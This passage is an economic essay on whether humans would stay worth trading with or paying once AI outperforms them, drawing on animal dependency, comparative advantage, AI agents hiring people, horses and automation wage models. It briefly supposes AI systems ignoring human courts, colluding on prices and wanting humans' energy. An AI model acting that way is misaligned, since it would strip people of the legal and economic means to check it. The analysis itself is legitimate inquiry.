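The proposed bonobo credits would pay villages to keep their forest. Suppose a village could earn $15 a year from farming a hectare, and a credit paid it $20 to leave the trees alone. The village would be better off keeping the forest. If a palm-oil company then offered $100 a year, the credit would have to rise above $100 to protect the forest. The bonobos would need the hectare as much as before but couldn't raise the payment themselves, so they would depend on donors who cared enough about them to pay more than five times as much.

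The difference between an owner and a dependant matters most when they could lose their home. An owner can refuse to sell if he values his home more than a buyer's offer. Dependants such as bonobos can lose a place they have lived in for generations because somebody else stops paying.

### Who enforces an animal's claim

The simplest way people have tried to give animals firmer claims is a trust for a pet, which every American state now allows. An owner sets aside money and names a trustee to spend it on the animal, and often a separate carer to look after it. The animal can't complain if the trustee spends too little, so another person or a court has to check. A trustee or carer who inherits whatever is left when the animal dies also has a conflict of interest.

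A court may also decide that a pet has too much money. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her Maltese, Trouble, and in 2008 a judge cut this to $2 million. The cut probably didn't harm the dog, since $2 million was still far more than it could need. But people decided how much money the dog could use, and the other $10 million went to people instead.

Lawyers have also asked courts to treat apes and elephants as legal persons. Most of these cases concern habeas corpus, which lets prisoners challenge unlawful detention. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled 5–2 that this right did not extend to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Colorado's supreme court rejected a similar case on behalf of five elephants in January 2025. A judge in Argentina took the opposite view in 2016 and ordered a zoo to release a chimpanzee named Cecilia, who went to a sanctuary in Brazil.

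The outcome of Cecilia's case is the best an animal could expect from this approach, and she received no wages or land. Her status changed from property to dependant. Humans brought the case and decided where she should live afterwards. She may well be much happier in the sanctuary, but she could not choose a different one or dismiss her lawyers if she disliked their plan.

Gorillas in eastern Congo benefit from people's legal title to the forest. Most Grauer's gorillas live outside national parks, in forests that communities manage. Under Congolese law, a community can gain permanent rights to its ancestral forest if it manages the land sustainably. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund (2026) helps families do this in the 2,400-square-kilometre Nkuba Conservation Area. Communities now have title to 75% of it, and the fund reports that the killing of gorillas has stopped during its 15 years there.

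If that is right, this arrangement has done more for wild apes than any courtroom victory. It works because the residents gain from keeping the forest healthy and can defend their title in ways that gorillas can't. But it also leaves the gorillas dependent on that shared interest. If a mining company offered the residents enough money to change their minds, the gorillas would have no right to a share of it and no vote on whether to accept.

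The Interspecies Money project, which began with mountain gorillas in Rwanda, aims to give wild animals money of their own. Gorillas might then be able to pay people to remove snares or guard the forest, instead of waiting for a donor to think of it. But gorillas can't tell people what to buy, so somebody has to watch them, guess what they would want and release the money. A camera can show that a group avoids a certain valley, but not whether the cause is a snare, a rival group or a lack of food. An agent who guesses wrong will spend the gorillas' money on something they don't need, and a dishonest one can claim that they wanted whatever he sells.

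These problems arise because the gorillas cannot supervise the person who spends their money, so more money would not solve them. A fiduciary agent's duty can be enforced only if somebody can check the agent's work and punish a breach, and for animals another human always has to do this. Even animals that are numerous, useful or loved, such as cattle, sheepdogs and pets, do not control their share of what the economy produces.

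Humans start from a better position than animals because they can give instructions, read accounts and sue. Even a person who never works again could dismiss a bad trustee and hire another. But those powers depend on courts that can make the trustee obey. If AI systems ran the courts and could ignore human complaints, people would be much closer to the position of a pet with a trust fund. They might still live very comfortably, as the dog Trouble did on $2 million.

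## Whether dealing with humans would pay

Humans can read a contract and keep to it, but an AI system would still need a reason to offer them one. Economists' standard explanation for why a far more able party might do so is comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than someone else would. Even a party that is worse at making everything can have one. A superintelligence might therefore gain by dealing with people it could outperform at every task.

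### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an example in which production uses only energy. A human uses 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and 10,000 to make a cat video. The AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is at least 500 times as efficient at both.

The human could make one hamburger with the energy she uses to make a video, while the AI could make four with the energy it uses. So the human has a comparative advantage in videos, and both sides gain at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video. In the post, they settle on two. The human receives two hamburgers for her video, which would have taken her 20,000 joules to make, and the AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers instead of 20 on a video. The other exchange rates work out as follows.

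| Price of one video | Energy the human saves | Energy the AI saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hamburger | 0 J | 15 J |
| 2 hamburgers | 10,000 J | 10 J |
| 3 hamburgers | 20,000 J | 5 J |
| 4 hamburgers | 30,000 J | 0 J |

Both sides can still gain from trade if the AI gets better at making videos. Suppose it learns to make one for 4 joules. A video then takes the AI only as much energy as 0.8 hamburgers, so the human now sells hamburgers and buys videos. The gains disappear only if both sides face exactly the same trade-off between the goods. However, the AI can now save at most 1 joule per hamburger, down from 15 per video.

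Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that both sides could gain from trade, but not that the gain will be large or evenly split. At a price of two hamburgers per video, the AI saves only 10 joules, which might not be worth its attention, although the same trade halves the energy the human spends on her dinner. This is somewhat reassuring, because an AI system could be very generous to humans while giving up almost nothing. At 3.9 hamburgers per video, the human would get nearly four times as much food for her energy, and the AI would still come out half a joule ahead. But the theory doesn't imply that the AI would choose that price. It also assumes that each side will leave the other alone if they don't trade, but the LessWrong post argues that the AI would much rather have the human's energy than her videos.

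As with the building inspectors, the price depends heavily on how many people are selling. If 1,000 humans can make videos and one AI system wants 100 a day, they will undercut one another until the price is barely above one hamburger, their outside option. The 100 who sell are then hardly better off than the 900 who don't, and the AI keeps nearly the whole surplus.

With many AI buyers and few human sellers, the price would instead rise towards four hamburgers, the most any AI system would pay, because it could make the video itself at that price. An AI economy might well contain far more AI systems than people, so there could be many buyers. But if a handful of firms owned the systems, or if the systems agreed not to bid against one another, even a billion of them could act as a single buyer.

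### What it costs to make the deal

So far the example has left out transaction costs. The AI has to find someone who makes videos, explain what it wants, wait, check the result and deal with anyone who doesn't deliver. If this uses more than 10 joules, the AI won't buy a video for two hamburgers. The human could keep the sale by charging less. With transaction costs of 12 joules, for example, the AI would still gain at any price below 1.6 hamburgers. If transaction costs exceed 15 joules, no price benefits both sides.

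Comparative advantage depends only on ratios, but trade pays only if the savings exceed the transaction costs. Suppose the AI becomes ten times as efficient at everything, so that it needs half a joule to make a hamburger and 2 joules to make a video. A video still takes as much energy as four hamburgers, so the human's comparative advantage is the same as before. But the most the AI can save on a video has fallen from 15 joules to 1.5. The human is no quicker at reading instructions or making videos, so the AI loses as much as before by waiting for her, or more if it could now do more with the time. A superintelligence could therefore stop dealing with humans simply because it had become more efficient.

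AI systems could do a lot to reduce these costs. They could write one set of instructions for a million workers, do other work while waiting, and check a small sample of the results. They could also buy from a human firm that supervises its own staff, much as an importer never meets most of the people who make its goods. Explaining the work should take little effort, since AI systems already use human languages. Checking would be harder to speed up for work such as a legal argument or a piece of software, where finding a mistake can take nearly as long as redoing the work, but it should be much easier for a photograph of a particular street. Nobody knows how low these costs would go compared with the savings, so we can't tell from comparative advantage whether trade would happen.

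The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks human workers could be worth less than nothing. He points out that no office or high-tech factory would hire a moody seven-year-old. Employers would probably pay to keep him out, because he would mess things up. If the boy could legally found his own company, it would never get beyond a lemonade stand. Byrnes expects all humans to be in this position among advanced AI systems.

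The boy couldn't get the job even by offering to work for free, because he would cause more trouble than his work is worth. The same could easily be true of people working inside an AI system's own factories, where a slow or careless worker could hold up everything else. The argument is less convincing for goods that an AI system could buy at a distance. Adults do buy lemonade from children, whose stands across the street don't disrupt work in the office. But adults mostly buy it to be kind, and the children's parents still pay for their meals.

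### Whether an economy needs human customers

Another reason to expect AI systems to deal with humans is that firms need customers. If nobody had a job, the argument goes, nobody could buy what the machines made, and production would stop.

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, describes two companies that could do without human customers. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product to the other, either for money or in exchange for the other's product if that is cheap enough. They could keep growing, and eventually cover the universe in steel and mining robots, even if nobody else wanted either. Alexander doesn't know whether a whole economy could work like this, since the real one is vastly more complicated.

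The economist Anton Korinek reaches a similar conclusion by treating humans and machines as the same kind of economic unit. Both contribute work and use up resources. Humans eat food and machines use electricity, but he told the Darden School of Business that "the basic economic function is the same". A machine that needs power and spare parts is therefore a customer for them. In a paper with the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek considers two ways ordinary people could be left behind. The richest humans might enhance themselves until they were effectively a separate species, or autonomous machines might separate themselves from humanity entirely. He says an economy of, by and for machines is possible and wouldn't need humans to function.

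An economy needs buyers, but they don't have to be human. Alexander still gives two reasons to doubt that a machine economy would come about. The first companies have to sell to humans, because there is nobody else to sell to. Later companies can sell to those companies, but the chain of sales still ends with a human buyer. Humans also have to invest in the first companies, so he expects them to remain the ultimate stockholders. He thinks a closed loop of companies that sell to each other would form only by accident, or because some rich person paid for one.

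The first of these reasons seems weaker than the second. A robot company that began by supplying a carmaker that sells to humans could, thirty years later, be getting nearly all its orders from a steel company, without anyone having intended it. Ownership is a better safeguard, since shareholders can ask for dividends whoever the company's customers are, as long as their rights as owners are still respected.

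Human customers also need an income. Byrnes thinks the only remotely plausible human jobs would be ones that appeal to human consumers, but he doesn't expect these to support people for long. Suppose a town's singers, teachers and cooks earn their living from one another. Each time one of them buys food or medicine made by AI systems, some money leaves the town. If the AI systems buy nothing in return, the town eventually runs out of money. Jobs like these could share out income that humans got from somewhere else, such as investments or welfare payments, but they couldn't replace that income.

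Even human customers may not insist on human workers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants in the United States. People designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI model made each competing game by giving the same agent a single instruction, without testing the result. Buyers stated how much they would pay to play each game for about a minute instead of a plain version of it. In the first study, they offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human ones. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's.

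Telling buyers whether a human or the AI had designed a game made no clear difference. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human designers' games when buyers weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were. Buyers who weren't told couldn't work out who the designer was. The human designers had expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

These results are evidence against a general preference for things made by humans, at least when the product is cheap and the maker is a stranger. They are weak evidence about live music, nursing or sport, where the person is a large part of what the customer pays for. The human designers also had an AI write all their code, so buyers were choosing between two kinds of AI-built game.

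### A model in which the two economies separate

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that closely parallels the town that slowly runs out of money. In the model, parties, human or AI, buy from themselves and from one another. The total amount of money never changes, and each party spends a fixed share of its money on each seller. Each party cares only about how well it does in the long run.

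Take two parties, A and B. A spends a share *p* of its money on B's products and the rest on its own. B spends a share *q* on A's products and the rest on its own. Each dollar gives A a utility of *a* if it spends the dollar on itself, and *b* if it spends the dollar with B. In the long run, A holds a fraction *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. Its utility is the money it holds multiplied by what each dollar gets it:

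V(A) = *q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Buying from B may get A more for each dollar, but it leaves A with fewer dollars. Suppose B spends all its money with A, so *q* = 1. If A spends all its money with B, each ends up with half the money, and A's utility is *b*/2. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and a utility of *a*. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile only if *b* is at least twice *a*. The same applies to B. Cai and colleagues prove that the two will trade in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much per dollar from the other as from itself. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own spending.) Even if both meet this condition, no trade at all is also an equilibrium, because a party that buys from someone who never buys back eventually has no money left.

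The hamburger trade would barely meet this rule if we counted energy instead of money. At two hamburgers per video, each side gets exactly twice as much for its energy as it would alone. At three, the human gets three times as much but the AI gets only a third more, so the AI would make its own videos.

A trade that fails the test could still help both sides. Suppose each side starts with half the money and gets a utility of 1 per dollar spent on its own products and 1.5 per dollar spent on the other's. With full trade each side gets 0.75, compared with 0.5 without trade. The trade breaks down because either side could reach 1 by selling without buying, as long as the other kept spending. A real customer would probably notice that it was losing money and stop buying, so the doubling rule seems to depend heavily on the assumption of fixed spending shares.

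The paper's title comes from a result about two powerful AI systems and two less capable humans. Cai and colleagues assume that either AI system gives any buyer more utility per dollar than either human does. In every equilibrium, the AI systems buy nothing from the humans, because they get more by spending the same money on themselves. The humans buy nothing from the AI systems either, because their money would never come back. The superintelligence is useless to the humans, but they are no worse off than before it arrived and can still trade with each other.

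This is a neat version of premise 2, with two economies running side by side, but its main assumption rules out comparative advantage. A human who sells a video for two hamburgers is a better supplier of videos than the AI itself, even though she uses 500 times as much energy. If nobody bought her videos, she could lower her price until somebody did, but the model doesn't allow this because it fixes what a dollar buys from each seller. The paper also treats everything a party sells as a single product, and leaves different types of product to future work. It therefore shows what would happen if humans were a worse buy than AI at every price they could accept, but gives no reason to think they would be.

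One of the paper's examples suggests why people might sometimes choose not to buy from AIs. A buyer can get a utility of 9.8 per dollar from a seller that spends 1% of its money with the buyer, or 1 per dollar from a seller that spends half its money with the buyer. In the long run, the buyer does best by spending everything with the second seller. An individual shopper would be foolish to copy this, since almost none of the money she spent locally would come back to her. A country deciding whether to buy everything from foreign AI firms might take the idea more seriously.

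### How open an AI economy would be

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ask the same question about whole markets. They discuss digital markets in which AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, trade with one another. They call such a market permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a huge and very permeable agent economy to emerge by accident if nobody intervenes. In the most permeable case, AI agents would simply take part in the existing economy.

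Tomašev and colleagues worry less that humans will be shut out of an economy of AI agents than that its problems will spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for which many people blame automated trading, share prices collapsed faster than people could react. A crash among AI agents could likewise spread to human businesses, which is a reason to keep the two economies partly separate. But Tomašev and colleagues think a fully sealed agent economy "would be useless". It would be useless to the people who built it, since they would want something out of it. The steel and mining-robot companies, however, could keep going even though they would be just as useless to people.

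An agent economy might also become partly closed without anyone planning it, if transaction costs made it difficult for humans and AI systems to do business with each other. This is the same problem as with the video, but across a whole economy. The closure would be hard to reverse, because no single company or government decides how open the market is.

In an open market, people could have AI assistants bargain for them. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. So a person with a weak assistant might sell her videos for little more than one hamburger while her neighbour got three. But even the best assistant couldn't get her five, because at that price the AI buyer would make its own video instead.

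### AI agents that hire people

A few AI agents already hire humans, or try to. The best-known service is RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can pay them to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

Workers signed up much faster than jobs appeared. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 public job listings on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. The listings had places for 12,049 workers, and the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for each place. The median listing had 29 applications and offered $25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than $10. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker as hired. One of the researchers tried a small job, following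 an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted his application or paid him.

With so many sellers and so few buyers, we would expect pay to fall towards the workers' outside option. We can't tell from the listings whether it did, because most offered a fixed price and didn't record how long the work took. We also don't know how many of the buyers were AI agents. Only about a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, and a person could have been behind any of those. But some agents may have posted through the ordinary website, so the share could also be higher.

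By the end of May the market had grown but was still small. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 listings for actual tasks, but posters had already cancelled 404 of them. The site labelled the poster as an agent or bot in only 71 listings, under 19 different names. Two rival services had one listing between them. RentAHuman's founders believe AI will create more demand for human work, according to the company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, but these numbers are too small and too early to support or refute that belief.

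YeckehZaare mainly studied what workers had to do to prove that they had finished a job. Of the 779 listings, 37% asked for a photograph, 31% asked for proof of identity, and 19% required the worker to do something again later. Having the worker supply the evidence saves the buyer some checking, but it shifts part of the transaction cost to a worker who is already paid little. These figures cover only what posters asked for, since YeckehZaare didn't observe any finished work or payments.

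Some AI agents have also hired people for ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Another of the company's agents, which ran a café, read applications for a barista job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers.

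These agents found humans worth dealing with because they needed people to do physical work. But they were spending money that humans had given them, and they didn't have to make their promises binding. According to Fortune (2026), Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If Luna ordered too much stock and ran out of money, the workers could still claim their wages from Andon Labs, a company run by humans, in a human court.

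## What human work would be worth

If Luna could have rented a machine to do the physical work in its shop, the rent would have limited what Luna would pay a person. Human work could therefore stay useful and still earn too little to live on.

### The wage ceiling

Comparative advantage doesn't remove this limit. In the hamburger example, the AI would give at most four hamburgers for a video. If the human can make one video a day and needs five hamburgers a day to stay alive, she can't survive on any trade the AI would accept, even though she has a comparative advantage in videos and four hamburgers are better than the one she could make for herself.

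The limit comes from the employer's alternatives. An employer who needs an hour of work can pay a person a wage *w*, or rent a machine for the *t* hours it needs at a price of *r* per hour. Hiring the person may add transaction costs *c*. The employer will prefer the person only if *w* + *c* is no more than *r* × *t*, so the highest wage she can get is:

*w* = *r* × *t* − *c*

Suppose the machine time that replaces an hour of labour costs $0.10, and there are no extra transaction costs. Someone who works eight hours can then earn at most $0.80 a day, which is below any official poverty line. If she learns to work twice as fast, she can still earn at most $1.60. A minimum wage of $10 an hour wouldn't help her either, because the employer would use the machine.

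Much of the research on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), used here to mean AI that can do all the work humans can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that a job can always exist for someone who will accept an arbitrarily low wage. The important question is whether the job pays enough to buy food.

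The same $0.80 might buy more food than it does now, because cheap machines would also replace farm workers and lorry drivers. But every meal would still take some land and energy, and cheap labour doesn't create more land. A person can live from her work only if her wage ceiling is higher than her cost of living.

### What happened to the horses

In the United States, horses fell below that line within about forty years. Earlier technology had benefited them. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017) quotes an account in which the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways had replaced the stagecoach. When horses lost one kind of work, people found other work for them, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that inventions such as the canal made horses many times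 more productive.

The internal combustion engine was different because it could replace horses almost everywhere. According to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, the number of horses and mules fell from over 25 million in 1920 to just over 3 million in 1960, or about 5% a year. As late as 1915, a tractor sales booklet assured readers that some horses would always have to be kept.

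Nick Bostrom uses horses as a warning about human wages, in a passage that the blog Afflictor quotes. Owners sold many of their unwanted horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. Bostrom writes that the animals "had no alternative employment through which to earn their keep". He says their population fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Nobody disputes that the population collapsed, but the second figure looks too low unless he leaves out mules.

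Horses could still pull as well as before, but lorries made their work less valuable. Suppose a horse's hauling was worth $2 a day to its owner and the horse cost $1.50 a day to keep. If a lorry could then haul the same load for $1, the horse would save its owner only $1 a day, and he would lose 50 cents a day by keeping it. In economic terms, the horse's marginal product, meaning what one more horse adds to its owner's income, would have fallen below its upkeep.

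Horses were replaced even though they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Their food wasn't the problem, since the economist Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that calories became cheaper over this period. The expensive parts of keeping a horse were urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after it, and both had more profitable uses once motor vehicles arrived.

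Horse numbers have partly recovered, to around ten million according to *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007). *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that their numbers would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride. So affection supports a large population of horses, but a much smaller one than work did.

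Unlike horses, humans can own property and vote, so they can hold shares in the companies that automate their work or vote to tax those companies and distribute the money. A person whose work is worth nothing can still live on dividends or a pension, and an employer who no longer wants her can't sell her for slaughter, as horse owners could. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as their wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, but the distinction between wages and income is sound. The history of horses is a good guide to what could happen to wages, but not to what would happen to people who kept their property and political rights.

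### Could scarce computing power keep wages up?

The price of machine time sets the wage ceiling, and Smith argues that this price could stay high. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task. But unlike people, AI needs computing power, or compute. However much compute there is, owners who use it for one job give up using it for another.

His example is a doctor's appointment. An AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor provides $200. The compute that runs the AI doctor could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. So it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI doctor provides five times as much value.

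This works only while compute is expensive. If the AI doctor costs $2,000, the patient will prefer a human who charges up to $200. If the price falls to $900, he gains $100 from seeing the AI, so the human can charge at most $100. Below $800, he gains more than $200 from the AI and would turn down the human doctor even if she worked for free, though her skill hasn't changed.

Smith argues that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, even if compute became cheap. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more, and that spending raises the value of AI's best uses.

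However, the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that still gets some, not on the best use. If there is enough compute for all the $2,000 engineering jobs, the rest will go to medicine. If there is enough for every patient too, the remainder will go to something worth less, perhaps $300, and the price will fall to about that level. Smith's argument therefore works only if valuable new uses appear at least as fast as new computers. They may, since people have repeatedly found new uses for human labour, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it. Steve Newman objects more broadly in Am I Stronger Yet's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions, which stop holding far from the situation economists designed the model for.

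### When AI competes for energy and land

Smith himself makes an important exception for energy, which, unlike compute, humans need as well as AI. If AI's owners can turn more energy directly into compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. When he reposted his 2024 essay two years later, he emphasised this danger and called for laws to limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

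Scarce energy would raise the wage ceiling by making machine time more expensive, but it would also raise the cost of a person's upkeep. In an example with invented figures, an hour of machine time can replace an hour of human labour and costs 5 cents for chips and 5 cents for energy and land. A person's daily upkeep takes $2 worth of energy and land, plus half an hour of machine time to grow and deliver her food.

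| Situation | Machine time per hour | Most she can earn in 8 hours | Her upkeep per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.10 | $0.80 | $2.05 |
| Chips cost ten times as much | $0.55 | $4.40 | $2.28 |
| Energy and land cost ten times as much | $0.55 | $4.40 | $20.28 |

Her highest possible wage is the same in the last two rows. She can live on it and save nearly half when chips are scarce, but it covers less than a quarter of her upkeep when energy and land are scarce. This is because she uses $2 worth of energy and land a day at the original prices and the machine that replaces her uses 40 cents' worth, a gap that no increase in those prices could close.

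So Smith's hopeful case requires chips to be the main shortage. As evidence, he points out that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy makes compute expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, but he gives examples of markets sending resources to distant buyers while local people went short. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households with too little, and growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

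### Models of wages after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to this point. It divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. More of one task can't easily make up for too little of another. If machines can do everything except inspect buildings, for example, inspectors become very valuable, because cheap bricks and designs are of little use without inspections.

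Automation makes the economy richer, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it also forces workers into a shrinking set of tasks. Once enough workers compete for those tasks, their work is no longer scarce, and they earn only what a machine could earn. Building more machines can make human work scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

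Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
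| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, the wage is about 1.40 units of output. The collapse cuts it by nearly two-thirds, to 0.50. In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy then grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at 0.50.

Smith is reassured that the wage doesn't fall to zero. But the model leaves out living costs, so we can't use it to judge whether anyone could live on 0.50. It also assumes that one unit of labour does as much of an automated task as one unit of capital. If machines became a hundred times as productive as people at the same cost, the wage ceiling would be far lower.

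Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and assume that it earns 10% of all income. With this addition, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. In the long run the wage falls to 0.14 units. But if AI also automates research, better technology can make wages rise again after they collapse. Korinek and Suh think that both effects are likely and that shortages of fixed resources will eventually hold back growth, but they don't model the two effects together.

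Their treatment of chips weakens Smith's argument. Chips can earn very high returns while they are scarce, but those returns encourage people to build more chip factories. After an adjustment period, which could be long, chips earn the same return as any other equipment. Investors therefore have a strong reason to end the chip shortage that helps workers in Smith's example, though they could not end a shortage of land in the same way.

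Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. It distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although some people may still do it alongside them. Those people earn exactly the value of the compute they save, which is the wage ceiling. Some supplementary work may be done only by people, but they earn less than the ceiling, since otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs too.

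In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect this model to the debate about trading with ants. They suggest that it formalises the idea that a superior being might still find weaker ones useful because its own time has other uses. Wages in the model are positive for this reason, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero as compute grows.

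Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ and might reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. Eight billion brains would together perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, less than one part in 10²⁶ of that long-run figure. On the same estimates, though, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold just to match all human brains. Labour's share could still fall long before then, because a program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

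A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they would produce more there than they add to the AI economy, the market is using their labour inefficiently, which his assumption of perfect competition rules out. An individual worker, such as a radiologist, could still lose most of her salary while total wages rose.

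Restrepo acknowledges that the workers in this zone would need land and energy. If they had to outbid AI firms for these, they might not be able to afford their old way of life. Wild bonobos have something like a zone of their own, but they keep it only until people who can pay for the forest want it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. This is more reassuring for workers who own land than for those who rent it, because higher rents could account for the rise.

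Barnett puts this shortage at the centre of his argument. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*Y* is output, *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AI workers count as labour, so building more of them increases *L*. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 10⁻ᶜ. With *c* = 0.1, a tenfold expansion lowers the wage by about 21%, and a thousandfold expansion halves it.

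Better technology could easily offset this for a while. In the same example, productivity growth of 1% a year would make up for a tenfold expansion in about 23 years. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But he doubts technology can improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers will push wages down.

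In the past, starvation put a floor under wages. If they fell too low, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers would remove this floor, because they could keep working at wages that wouldn't feed a human. The new floor would be the cost of running an AI worker. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds don't come from the formula, and they depend heavily on how fast AI, factories and technology each grow.

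Restrepo and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Workers do well in Restrepo's analysis because he assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, while they do badly in Barnett's because land runs short. The combined case for low wages is strong over the very long run, but it is a weak basis for forecasting wages in any particular decade.

### Work for which buyers want a human

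The wage ceiling applies only if the buyer accepts a machine's work as a substitute. A parent may want a human to teach her child, or a congregation may insist on a human priest. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, opens with such work, the "relational sector", as something that might stay scarce.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, wages can keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when machines could do everything. But the preference for humans in these jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending anyone to a biased human court. Robot priests might also become so convincing that people couldn't tell them from human ones.

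Restrepo raises the same doubt about care, asking whether people would keep sick children away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Most parents surely wouldn't. He still expects hospitality, live performance and entertainment to offer people work, partly because they may be expensive to copy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers cared little whether a human had designed their computer game, which suggests that the preference for humans is narrower than workers hope.

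A government could also reserve jobs by law. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a planner slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, and they grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Automating the work and paying people an income would then be cheaper, if whoever controlled the output were willing to share it.

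The economist Patrick Francois (2019) argues in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* that one kind of human work could last even if machines did everything else better, because people would still have to decide what the machines should aim for. Suppose a society tells its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, and by 2050 most people care just as much about the welfare of other mammals. Somebody has to find out what the machines are doing to animals, explain it to voters and change the instructions, since a machine that follows the 2035 instructions can't settle whether people still agree with them.

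This is a good reason for humans to stay involved, but a weaker reason to expect them to earn a living. Voters usually aren't paid for their decisions, so a government would have to choose to pay for this work. Francois also assumes that fail-safes keep the machines under human control.

All these jobs depend on money from elsewhere, as did those in the town whose singers, teachers and cooks worked for one another. Suppose the town's residents receive $1 million a year in dividends and spend 20 cents of every dollar they get on one another's services. The first round of spending gives local workers $200,000. They spend a fifth of that on local services, which adds $40,000. The next round adds $8,000, and so on, for a total of $250,000.

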